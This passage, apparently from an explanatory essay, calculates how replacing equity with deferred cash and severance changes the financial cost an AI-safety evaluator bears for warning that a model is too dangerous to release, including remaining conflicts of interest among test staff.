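| Total | $12 million | $13.6 million |

The company spends $9.6 million more in cash but gives away $8 million less in shares, so the net cost is $1.6 million. If there is a 5% chance that it will have to pay the severance, that adds $100,000 to the expected cost. The evaluator takes the bigger risk, because if the share price tripled, the old equity would be worth $24 million and the $1.6 million supplement would seem small compensation for giving it up.

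Suppose that after two years the evaluator has sold no shares and is about to warn that a model is too dangerous to release. As in the earlier example, there is a 30% chance that the company will cancel the release, which would lower the share price by 10%. The warning would also raise the evaluator's chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and the next-best job pays $2 million a year.

| Expected cost of the warning | Old package | New package |
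|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share price | $240,000 | $0 |
| Higher chance of dismissal | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $340,000 | $40,000 |

Under the new terms, an evaluator who lost the job would earn $2.8 million less over the remaining two years but receive $2 million in severance, which leaves a loss of $800,000. Five per cent of that is $40,000. Severance above $2.8 million would be too high, because the evaluator would profit from being dismissed.

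The narrow condition for cancelling deferred pay matters for a similar reason. If the company could cancel the money whenever an approved model caused harm, the evaluator would have a reason to reject every model. Under the narrower condition, the evaluator loses nothing for an honest mistake but risks losing $1.6 million for hiding a bad result after two years.

The deferred cash leaves the evaluator with a small financial interest in the company's survival, because American tax rules generally require such money to remain within reach of the company's creditors. A warning that raised the chance of bankruptcy by one in a thousand would cost the evaluator $1,600 on average, which is too little to worry about.

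The remaining conflict comes mostly from the evaluator's friends, favourite charities and hopes of promotion. The new contract also doesn't cover the 30 people who run the tests. If they keep their equity, the evaluator will be judging evidence that shareholders collected and summarised. Giving each of the 30 similar terms at a quarter of the size would cost the company another $12 million in supplements over four years.
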